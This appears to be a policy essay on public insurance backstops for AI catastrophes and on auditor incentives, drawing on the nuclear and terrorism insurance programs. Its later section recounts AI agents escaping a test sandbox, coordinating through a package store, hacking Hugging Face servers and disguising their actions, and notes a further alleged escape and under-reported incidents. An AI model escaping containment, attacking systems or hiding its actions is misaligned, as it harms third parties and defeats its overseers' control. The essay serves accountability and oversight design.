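An insurer needs little capital to sell many policies if its clients' losses are unrelated. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of losing the full amount in a year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and $200 million would cover all claims in more than 99% of years. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a defect that causes every one of them to lose the full $10 million. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to be sure of paying them. If investors want a 10% return on the capital they put at risk, each business's premium rises from about $120,000 to $1.1 million.

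Few insurers could commit $10 billion to one risk, and those that could would want to know whether the chance of a loss was 1% or closer to 5%. CSIS uses the Berliner criteria, nine tests of whether a risk is insurable, and concludes that generative AI fails three of them: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much insurers can find out about their clients.

A government can tax and borrow, so it can pay for losses that would ruin an insurer. According to Trout and colleagues, the September 11 attacks destroyed about $42 billion of property (in 2026 dollars) and cost about $150 billion in total, including lost output. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Businesses whose loans required terrorism cover could no longer meet the terms, which grounded airlines and halted large construction projects. Government cover can limit the disruption caused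 when insurers withdraw, as well as pay for the initial losses.

No payment could compensate for a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that even governments are judgment-proof against such a loss, meaning they could not pay for it. A public scheme can therefore help only by making one less likely.

### Who pays after a nuclear accident

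The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to insure against harm to the public and caps their liability. Most proposals for an AI backstop borrow from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025, gives the current amounts.

Each operator buys $500 million of private liability insurance per site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. The pool's description of the policy, *Insurance*, shows that the $500 million is a limit for the site's whole lifetime, so a second accident there could draw only on what was left after the first.

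If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors taking part, this layer can raise about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as self-insurance by the industry. Operators pay nothing into it until an accident happens.

They then pay in installments. The U.S. Code caps the charge at $95.8 million per reactor in total and $15 million a year, before inflation. If inflation has raised both caps equally, the yearly cap is now about $25 million, and a full charge would take seven years to collect. To pay victims sooner, the commission can ask Congress for the money or borrow it from the Treasury, then repay it with interest from later installments. It can also guarantee the payments of an operator that runs short of cash. In return, it can take a claim on the plant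 and its revenue and make the operator agree to lose its license automatically.

If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, each operator owes up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes.

| Damage to the public | Site's own insurance | Charge on all reactors | 5% surcharge | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
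| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $12 billion | $500 million | $11.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15 billion | $750 million | $33.7 billion |

Under the statute, if the damage exceeds the operators' liability, Congress "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully and promptly. Congress must therefore consider the matter, but the statute sets aside no money and gives victims no sum to sue for. This is a weaker commitment than Trout and colleagues describe when they write that the government covers the layer above the industry's, or than CSIS describes when it writes that the government backs both private layers. Congress may also tax the operators to pay for any relief. The liability cap prevents victims from claiming the missing $33.7 billion from the company that caused the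 accident.

The same statute does require the government to indemnify the Department of Energy's contractors for up to $10 billion per accident, before adjustment for inflation. The government must also provide up to $500 million for licensees that need less than $560 million of private cover. Anyone who wants to copy Price-Anderson for AI should therefore say whether they mean the actual law for large reactors, which would leave the victims of the worst accidents dependent on a future Congress, or the version its admirers describe, which could commit taxpayers to an unlimited sum.

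The scheme worked well in its best-known test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers had money ready and advanced living expenses to evacuees. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, half of the $140 million then available from private insurers, so the accident did not test the industry's shared layer.

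### How the terrorism program shares a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their clients do not have to buy it, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026).

Before the government pays anything, the Treasury secretary must certify an attack as terrorism, and the secretary can do so only if the attack causes more than $5 million in insured losses. Under the Act as amended, the industry's insured losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business that the program covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the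 insurer pays the rest. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for losses beyond that amount.

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums faces $1 billion in claims after a large attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The government pays $640 million.

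Insurers pay no upfront fee for this protection. Unless losses exceed a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The surcharges must raise 140% of the amount due, so if the Treasury had to recover $4 billion, policyholders would pay $5.6 billion. After an attack with losses above the threshold, the Treasury can choose whether to recover the rest.

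The program expires at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). Its bill would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions would last seven years but differ on key thresholds, so as of September 29 the two chambers still had to agree on one text (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

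### Evidence that public cover makes people careless

A nuclear operator's payments barely depend on how safely it runs its plant. The statutory fee for a federal indemnity is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, so a plant with three million kilowatts would owe $90,000 before any discount, however safely it was run. Trout argues that the only behavior such fees could have encouraged was building less powerful plants. The industry's shared layer of cover has the same weakness. After a $12 billion accident, every operator, including the one at fault, would owe about $121 million per reactor.

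An operator has other reasons to be careful. An accident could destroy its plant, and other operators have a reason to watch it because they would share the bill. The commission also requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. Only one mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, currently sells this cover, and Trout and colleagues consider it critical to the industry's success in policing itself. These are arguments about incentives, and nobody can easily measure how much the liability cap has reduced operators' care, because safety regulators also inspect the plants.

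Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. "Straight subsidy" is too strong for moderate attacks, since buyers of commercial insurance repay the Treasury with a 40% surcharge. But buyers repay whether or not they had guarded their buildings well. The program had never paid a claim when the House voted to renew it, so any evidence of moral hazard must come from how insurers and their clients behaved before an attack. The program's record can't show how much moral hazard would add to the damage.

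Moral hazard should be a greater worry with AI than with terrorism. A building's owner can install barriers but has little influence on whether terrorists attack, whereas an AI developer decides what to train, how well to guard it and when to release it.

### A compulsory indemnity priced by experts

Trout's 2024 proposal is meant to avoid the crude pricing of nuclear indemnities. Developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would deal with developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that the companies that create the risk would pay the fee.

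Officials would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities in a survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000 for a particular run, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. The developer could lower the fee by persuading the experts that the run was safer.

The experts might lie or answer without much thought, and nobody could check their answers against events for decades. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a training run has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a given disaster. Each also predicts how the other experts will answer. The organizers then pay the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted.

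Suppose the experts typically predict that 30% of the group will answer yes, and 45% do. "Yes" was 1.5 times as common as predicted, so it scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. "No" was less common than predicted, at 55% instead of 70%, so it scores ln(55/70), or about −0.24. Prelec's full formula also rewards accurate predictions.

Experts do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more colleagues to share that belief than an expert who believes it is low would. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her view is, which makes her honest answer the one most likely to be surprisingly common. But this works only if she expects most of the others to be honest too.

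Developers have a strong reason not to be honest. If a low answer would cut a developer's fee by $20 million, the developer would have to be paid more than that to answer honestly. Trout would instead ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to give low answers about everyone, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. However, a developer whose answers affect only its rivals has a reason to exaggerate. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

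The method rewards experts for sincere opinions, whether or not they are correct. If most experts overlook the same risk, they can all answer sincerely and still produce a fee that is ten times too low. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

He expects a survey to cost less than inspections and to protect secrets, because developers could reveal how risky their systems are without revealing how they work. But without non-public information, the independent experts would know little about a particular training run beyond its computing power, and the fee would repeat the mistake of charging nuclear plants by their size. A frontier AI audit could give the experts that information, so the survey would work better alongside audits than instead of them.

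Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the fees. If a single developer gave $5 million, the project would receive nothing from the fees. This favors research useful to the whole industry, but developers could cheat by backing one another's projects or by splitting one contribution among several names.

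The program's indemnity would be worthless in a catastrophe too large for the government to pay for. For that risk, the program's fee would in effect be a tax, which could still discourage dangerous training runs.

### Making developers pay for one another

A 2025 paper by Benjamin Gil Friedman discusses shared residual liability, under which the rest of the industry would pay the damages that a bankrupt developer could not. If a developer caused $100 billion in damage and could pay only $40 billion, four equal rivals would owe $15 billion each. Trout and colleagues list this as one possible way to compensate victims of an AI catastrophe, and argue that it would encourage developers to police one another.

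The nuclear industry shares its losses among 95 reactors, but a law that raised the same $15 billion from five AI developers would have to charge each of them $3 billion. A developer's rivals might also be least able to pay when victims needed the money. Most nuclear plants could probably go on selling electricity after an accident at one of them. But an AI catastrophe might lead investors to abandon the whole industry, or governments to order developers to stop using similar models, and one bankruptcy could then cause several more.

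A mutual insurer could reduce this danger by collecting money in advance and investing it outside the AI industry. But if five developers each paid in $200 million a year, the mutual would need 20 years to build a $20 billion reserve, ignoring returns and claims. Until then, it would have to buy reinsurance or rely on its members' promises. Trout and colleagues do not expect conventional insurers to supply most of the capacity.

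A mutual could charge careless members more. Shared liability would need a similar rule, such as a smaller share for developers that had passed a thorough audit. Otherwise a careful developer would owe as much as a reckless one for a rival's disaster.

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises the money before a disaster. Investors buy the bond, and a separate company holds their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest. If a specified catastrophe occurs, the money goes to cover the losses, and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond expires. Unlike a promise from a rival developer, the cover doesn't depend on anyone's solvency after the disaster.

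AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier developers. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would demand 10% to 14% interest because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Together, the developers would pay $50 million a year for average payouts of $7 million to $10 million a year. The cover would equal at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss, though the paper suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

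The interest would include a surcharge tied to an index of each developer's safety, which third-party audits would help to determine. This would give developers a reason to pass the audits and investors a reason to care about the audits' quality. But with only $10 million a year at stake, even a 50% discount would save a developer $5 million, far too little to justify delaying a major release.

The bond's trigger is also hard to define. If the bond paid out only after a court awarded damages, victims might wait years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but it might occur without causing harm or fail to occur in a real disaster. The proposal suggests setting the money aside after the measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

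AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest a catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors found the trigger confusing, or that they already owned too many AI shares, which would probably fall in value after the same disaster. Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. They add that someone still has to assess the risk before investors can take it on, so bonds can't replace audits.

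### A federal backstop in stages

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but delay it until the government has better data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would first set up a database of AI incidents, with reporting voluntary for routine failures and mandatory for severe ones. State insurance commissioners would identify which losses insurers no longer cover. Congress could then decide how much private cover to require and at what level of losses federal money should begin. CSIS cites a sketch in which about $500 million of private cover would pay first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

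Waiting has drawbacks if a catastrophe comes first, but the order is sensible because a backstop written today would rest on guesses about the size of the losses and the gap in the market. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, doubt that the gap will last. CSIS reports their view that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted," since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But even a backstop that never pays out can lead developers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

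The terrorism program includes a cheap way to learn more about possible losses. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. The 2026 exercise combines a plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. An earlier exercise, about an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion, well over twice the program's annual cap. Carpenter and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They estimate that the entire terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

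The government would learn from the exercise how much damage a given disaster might do and which insurers would fail. To charge a fair price, it would also need to know how likely that disaster was, which the exercise would not show.

### Making cover depend on audits

If the government promises in advance to cover losses too large for insurers, it can ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules and fees. They also suggest that the government share summary scores from classified tests that no private auditor could run, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

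An audit could be one of these conditions. Suppose the state covers losses above $20 billion. It could charge a developer $50 million a year if the developer passes an AAL-2 audit and $150 million if it does not. Passing would save the developer $100 million a year, enough to pay for a very thorough audit and many of the resulting repairs. The developer would also have a strong incentive to find a lenient auditor, so the state should choose the auditor itself and pay for back-checks.

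If a developer that had failed its audit caused a disaster, the state should still pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer. Price-Anderson's rules for operators that can't pay their share offer a model for strengthening the state's claim to repayment. In exchange for cover, a developer could pledge its computing hardware and revenue and agree to lose its license if it failed to repay. The hardware would be better security than a model that had just caused a catastrophe, because thousands of other companies could use it. This arrangement would require a licensing system for frontier developers.

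Another problem with a voluntary scheme is that developers may expect the government to rescue them whether or not they join. Economists call it charity hazard when people take less care or buy less insurance because they expect government help. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or a critical industry.

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything to claims. Its expected loss is $40 million a year. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that the government would rescue it, its expected loss falls to $10 million, so it would turn down full cover at $30 million a year, even though that is less than its expected loss without a rescue. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth only $5 million a year to the developer instead of $20 million. Threatening to withhold the cover would achieve little,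 since the developer already expects to get most of it for free.

Compulsory fees and audits would solve the first half of this problem, because a developer couldn't avoid them by waiting for a rescue. The government could reduce the other half by committing in law to compensate victims while letting shareholders lose their stake. New owners would take over any systems that hospitals or the armed forces depended on. Politicians might still break this commitment under pressure, but it would be easier to keep than a threat to leave victims with nothing.

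### The case against a backstop

Price-Anderson encouraged companies to invest in nuclear power by capping their liability for an accident. Frontier AI does not lack investment. Trout and colleagues themselves report that technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure and worry that the boom is a bubble. A cheap public guarantee would add to the value of some of the world's richest companies and encourage them to expand a business whose risks private insurers had refused to take.

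A government backstop could also weaken deterrence if the law capped the developer's own liability. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and a precaution would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 1,000. With full liability, the precaution is worth $100 million to the developer. If the law capped its liability at $20 billion and the state paid the rest, the precaution would be worth only $20 million. The developer's incentive would not change if the backstop covered only losses above $100 billion, where its assets ran out, or if the state paid victims sooner but then recovered everything the developer could afford. An AI law could create a backstop without a liability cap.

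The price is harder to set. Suppose the state agrees to pay $50 billion after a catastrophe. A fair yearly fee is $50 million if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, but $500 million if it is one in 100. If the state charged the lower fee and the higher one was right, it could undercharge for years before a claim exposed the mistake, as the hypothetical fund for auditors could. Private insurers face the same uncertainty, but their owners lose money if they guess wrong, whereas the officials who set a public fee will probably have left office by the time a claim is made.

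Supporters reply that taxpayers already bear this risk without being paid for it, so even a badly priced fee would be an improvement. That is a good argument for the fee, but the government could charge developers for risk and require audits without promising to pay for their disasters. Illinois has required audits without offering developers any cover. The promise needs other justifications, such as paying victims quickly or preventing insurers from abandoning thousands of ordinary businesses after an AI catastrophe. Those businesses and victims could receive public cover even if the developers' shareholders received none.

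## Which assumptions of the lending model hold for AI audits

A lender can safely share its losses with the state partly because it sees a missed payment, usually within the term of the loan. It also bears the loss itself and can't lose more than it is owed. Most defaults are largely independent of one another, and there are enough of them each year to set a price. An AI audit, however, can go wrong without anyone noticing. The damage has no natural limit, and much of it falls on people who had no part in the audit.

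The best recent evidence on these differences comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What an audit could have found before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, it ran the tests in a sandbox (an environment meant to be isolated from the internet) with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out through a shared store of software packages. They then found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, and between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that 1,200 agents had used the store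 to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

There had been signs of trouble for two months. The table shows what an auditor with full access could have learned by each of four dates.

| Audit ends | What had happened inside OpenAI | Could the auditor have warned of a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| March 16 | No known messages between agents through the store | Only in general terms |
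| May 31 | Agents had left one another notes in the store and used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed | Yes, by reading the logs or interviewing that team |
| June 30 | A security tool had raised an alert, and on-call staff had advised that the test could continue | Yes, and it could have challenged that advice |
| July 7 | Staff had found that agents controlled the store, made repairs and resumed testing | Yes, and it could have objected to the restart |

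The agents escaped again on July 8 through a previously unknown flaw. Even the best auditor might have missed it but could still have advised OpenAI to disconnect the store or stop the tests.

The outside assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) ended on March 16. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also expected such deployments to become much harder to stop in the coming months. The forecast was good, but the assessment could not have identified a message board that agents first built in May. An insurer that held METR responsible for the breach would punish it for an event it had broadly predicted.

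Timing matters more in AI audits than in lending. The agents left their first note on May 12 and escaped for the last time before the attack on July 8, 57 days later. An auditor who visited OpenAI on one random day a year would have only a 16% chance of arriving in that period. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. A review triggered by the internet access in May would have left six weeks to fix the problem.

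Monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on September 20. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

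### Who traced the harm and who paid for it

A bank knows which borrower has defaulted, but after the July breach, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on July 20, after finding Hugging Face login details among files they had stored. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

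The companies could trace the attack because both had kept records, but agents can tamper with records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Developers should therefore keep logs where their agents can't alter them.

Outsiders may not hear about most incidents. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The allegations are unproven, and not all of the 80 cases were successful attacks. If the figures are right, an insurer that relied on public reports would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

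Tracing harm to a developer is still easier than tracing it to an audit. A claimant suing an auditor would have to show that a careful auditor would have found the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert would make the second point hard to prove, since its own staff had found the message board and let the test continue. A California law signed in 2025 makes it easier to hold developers responsible, because defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but it does not make auditors liable (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

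Independent investigations would help, provided the investigator can decide what to examine. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the events in May. OpenAI also excluded its own response and planned repairs, and it could redact non-public information. An evaluator can evidently depend on a developer's goodwill even when it charges no fee. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It says it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

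A guarantee would not solve this problem. The state would do better to improve information and enforcement, as Anginer and colleagues argued about student loans. For AI audits, that could mean requiring incident reports and giving an investigator the legal right to see the evidence.

The two companies bore most of the costs of the breach. Hugging Face had to investigate and contain it. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing. The computing was meant for developing better cyber defenses, according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Delangue said his company, which has about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish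 for a long legal fight. When asked whether OpenAI had responded to the request for computing, he said only that the talks were going well.

OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing to analyze the incident, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), though this may have come from its existing research budget. It also faces at least two lawsuits. In one, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is asking a court to bar OpenAI from similar conduct. OpenAI calls that suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

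California is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties could reach $400,000, but it could count violations differently. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Neither suit targets an outside evaluator.

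Lawmakers could make auditors liable, but that might conflict with another useful reform, making the developer alone liable. Trout finds that insurers do most to reduce harm when the law holds a single party liable, imposes liability regardless of fault, or does both. If only the developer is liable, victims know whom to sue and the developer's insurer has a clear reason to demand precautions. But the auditor would then owe victims nothing, so it would need another reason to be careful.

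### Slow claims, shared failures and unlimited losses

A lender usually learns within the term of the loan whether the borrower will repay. The Hugging Face breach came to light within days, but nobody knows when the lawsuits will end. A large claim against a developer can take years even when the harm is easy to count. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using pirated books, and a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, according to Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, four times the minimum payment per work under copyright law. That minimum gave the parties a starting point for negotiation, but there is no equivalent for harm caused by an escaped AI agent.

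At 5% interest, a payment due in two years costs the payer about 91% as much as one due today, and a payment due in ten years costs about 61% as much. People who expect to leave the firm before the payment is due discount it further. A scheme could shorten the delay by holding back part of the auditor's fee and deciding within months whether the work was adequate.

A lender can lose no more than the amount it chose to lend. A contract can also cap what an auditor pays, but it can't limit the harm itself. The damage at Hugging Face was modest. The company said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently linked to the tests. But nothing about the agents' escape guaranteed that the damage would stay small.

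AI failures are more likely than loan defaults to share a cause, even across companies, because developers use similar methods. In the weeks after the July breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Audits can fail together too. METR assessed all four companies in its spring report in a single exercise. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion about any one company. It would be wrong about all four once in 160,000 times if its errors were independent, but 5% of the time if they all came from one flaw in its method. A guarantor should therefore limit how much it covers for any one auditor or method, and pay for some audits that use a different approach.

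### Using near misses to set a price

Lenders can learn from thousands of defaults. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, but California's figure of more than 80 incidents at one company suggests that near misses could be common enough to study. Suppose a developer with good controls averages 20 near misses a year and one with poor controls averages 60. If near misses occur independently, an insurer could almost always tell the two developers apart from one year's counts.

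However, a developer would have a strong reason to hide some of its escapes if every report raised its premium. If the developer with poor controls reported only a third of its escapes, it would look as safe as the one with better controls. Compulsory reporting would therefore need a much larger penalty for concealing an incident than for having one.

Past incidents may also be a poor guide to how the next model will behave. Axios reports that OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded agents for using unintended methods, which can make the behavior more common. An escape rate measured in the spring could therefore underestimate the rate in the summer. An insurer would need to give recent incidents more weight and revise its price after each major training run. It would still have to guess how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

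### How much an auditor must keep

The lending formula assumes that a careless lender always bears its share of a loss, and bears it promptly. For an auditor, it needs two more terms. Let *a* be the chance that a failure is traced to the audit and paid for, and let *d* be the discount for delay, meaning the value today of one dollar paid when the claim is settled. The other terms are the same as before: *s* is the share of the loss that the auditor keeps, Δ*p* is how much careful work lowers the chance of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of the careful work. An auditor motivated only by damages takes care if

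*s* × *a* × *d* × Δ*p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

It also can't pay more than its capital, *K*, so *s* × *L* can be at most *K*.

Suppose careful work costs an extra $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion harm by 2 percentage points. The extra work prevents $20 million of expected harm, ten times its cost. If *a* and *d* were both 1, as the lending model assumes, the auditor would need to keep only 10% of the loss, and a guarantor could cover the other 90%.

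If *a* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.8 (a delay of about four and a half years at 5% interest), an auditor that kept the whole loss would save 0.3 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $4.8 million, by being careful. Spending $2 million on careful work is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor keeps at least 42% of the loss, or $417 million. An auditor with $10 million of capital can keep only 1%, so careful work saves it $48,000, less than a fortieth of what the work costs.

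A value of 0.3 for *a* is plausible because a claim can fail at several points. Suppose there is a 90% chance that investigators trace the harm to the AI system, and a 70% chance that the victims then sue. If they sue, suppose there is an 80% chance that they can show a careful audit would have prevented the harm, and then a 60% chance that a court makes the auditor pay. The chance that all four happen is about 30%. It would have been lower in the Hugging Face case, because the main victim did not want to sue.

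### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the row that combines two changes.

| Assumption | Loss the auditor must keep | Value of careful work to an auditor with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $417 million | $48,000 |
| Payment is immediate (*d* = 1) | $333 million | $60,000 |
| Every failure is traced and paid for (*a* = 1) | $125 million | $160,000 |
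| Both of these | $100 million | $200,000 |
| Careful work prevents twice as much harm (Δ*p* = 4 points) | $208 million | $96,000 |
| Careful work costs half as much (*c* = $1 million) | $208 million | $48,000 |
| Few failures are traced and paid for (*a* = 0.1) | $1.25 billion, more than the whole loss | $16,000 |

For a small auditor, the shortage of capital matters most. Even if courts traced every failure and made the auditor pay at once, careful work would be worth only a tenth of what it costs the auditor. The auditor would need $100 million of capital before damages alone could give it enough reason to work carefully. Faster courts would help least, because removing the delay would raise the value of careful work by only a quarter.

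How careful a richer party is depends mostly on its chance of having to pay. In the example, if that chance falls below 12.5%, no split of the loss makes the auditor careful, however rich it is.

The size of the loss affects the share an auditor must bear but not the dollar amount. The same $417 million would be 42% of a $1 billion loss or about 4% of a $10 billion one. A state could therefore guarantee a much larger share of a very large loss without weakening the auditor's incentive, but only if the auditor had $417 million to lose. Requiring auditors to bear 4% of the loss would not create that incentive for a firm with only $10 million.

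The developer or its insurer is better placed to hold this stake. If the law made developers liable regardless of fault, victims would need only the first two steps, tracing the harm and suing, which gives a 63% chance of payment. An insurer would then need about $198 million at stake to justify paying $2 million for careful work, which is still about four times the limit of the largest specialist AI policies. A developer that could pay the whole $1 billion would expect a careful audit to save it about $10 million, so it would gain unless the audit was likely to cost it more than $8 million in other ways, such as by delaying a release.

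Δ*p* also depends on how the developer responds to the audit. Suppose careful work raises the chance of finding a serious weakness by 50 percentage points. The developer fixes 80% of the weaknesses that auditors report, and an unfixed one has a 5% chance of causing the harm. Multiplying these figures gives the example's Δ*p* of 2 percentage points. If the developer fixed only a quarter of the weaknesses, Δ*p* would fall to about 0.6 points, and the auditor would have to keep $1.3 billion of a $1 billion loss to have enough reason to do the work. So no share of the damages would persuade the auditor, even though the work would prevent $6.25 million of expected harm for $2 million. Requiring the developer to act on serious findings, or to explain to a regulator why it has not, would therefore strengthen the auditor's incentive too.

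Nobody can measure these numbers well for frontier AI, and the formula leaves out reputation, which may matter more to METR than any claim for damages. But moderate errors in the estimates would not close the gap between $48,000 and $2 million.

### Replacing damages with back-checks

A back-check avoids most of the weak links, because the auditor can lose money without any harm, lawsuit or long delay. Suppose a second auditor repeats a quarter of all audits and always catches careless work. An auditor that saves $2 million by being careless then has a 25% chance of paying a penalty, so a penalty of $8 million would deter it. An auditor with $10 million of capital could pay that. Damages would require a stake 52 times as large to create the same incentive.

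If the second auditor catches only half of the careless work it examines, the penalty must rise to $16 million, which this auditor can't pay. Checking half of all audits instead of a quarter would bring the penalty back to $8 million. If each back-check cost $2 million, these checks would add an average of $1 million per audit, much less than the $20 million of harm that careful work prevents.

A careful auditor can also lose its client. Suppose careful work has a 20% chance of producing a report that loses the auditor $5 million in future profit. That adds $1 million to the expected cost of being careful, bringing it to $3 million, and raises the penalty needed from $8 million to $12 million. If the developer can't dismiss the auditor, the extra $1 million disappears and an $8 million penalty is enough again. This is one reason to combine back-checks with assigned auditors, as the Gujarat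 experiment did.

Limited capital can still make carelessness profitable if an auditor has many clients. An auditor that was careless in ten audits at once would save $20 million. If its owners had already withdrawn that money, they could lose only the firm's remaining $10 million of capital. To reduce this risk, a scheme could withhold part of every fee until the deadline for a back-check has passed, or revoke an auditor's license after a single serious failure.

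A back-check by a second auditor requires preserved evidence from the time of the audit. OpenAI preserved the contents of the compromised software store when it took the store offline on July 5. If developers routinely preserved such evidence, a back-check of a May audit could establish whether the agents' notes were in the logs the auditor had received.

### Where the lending model works

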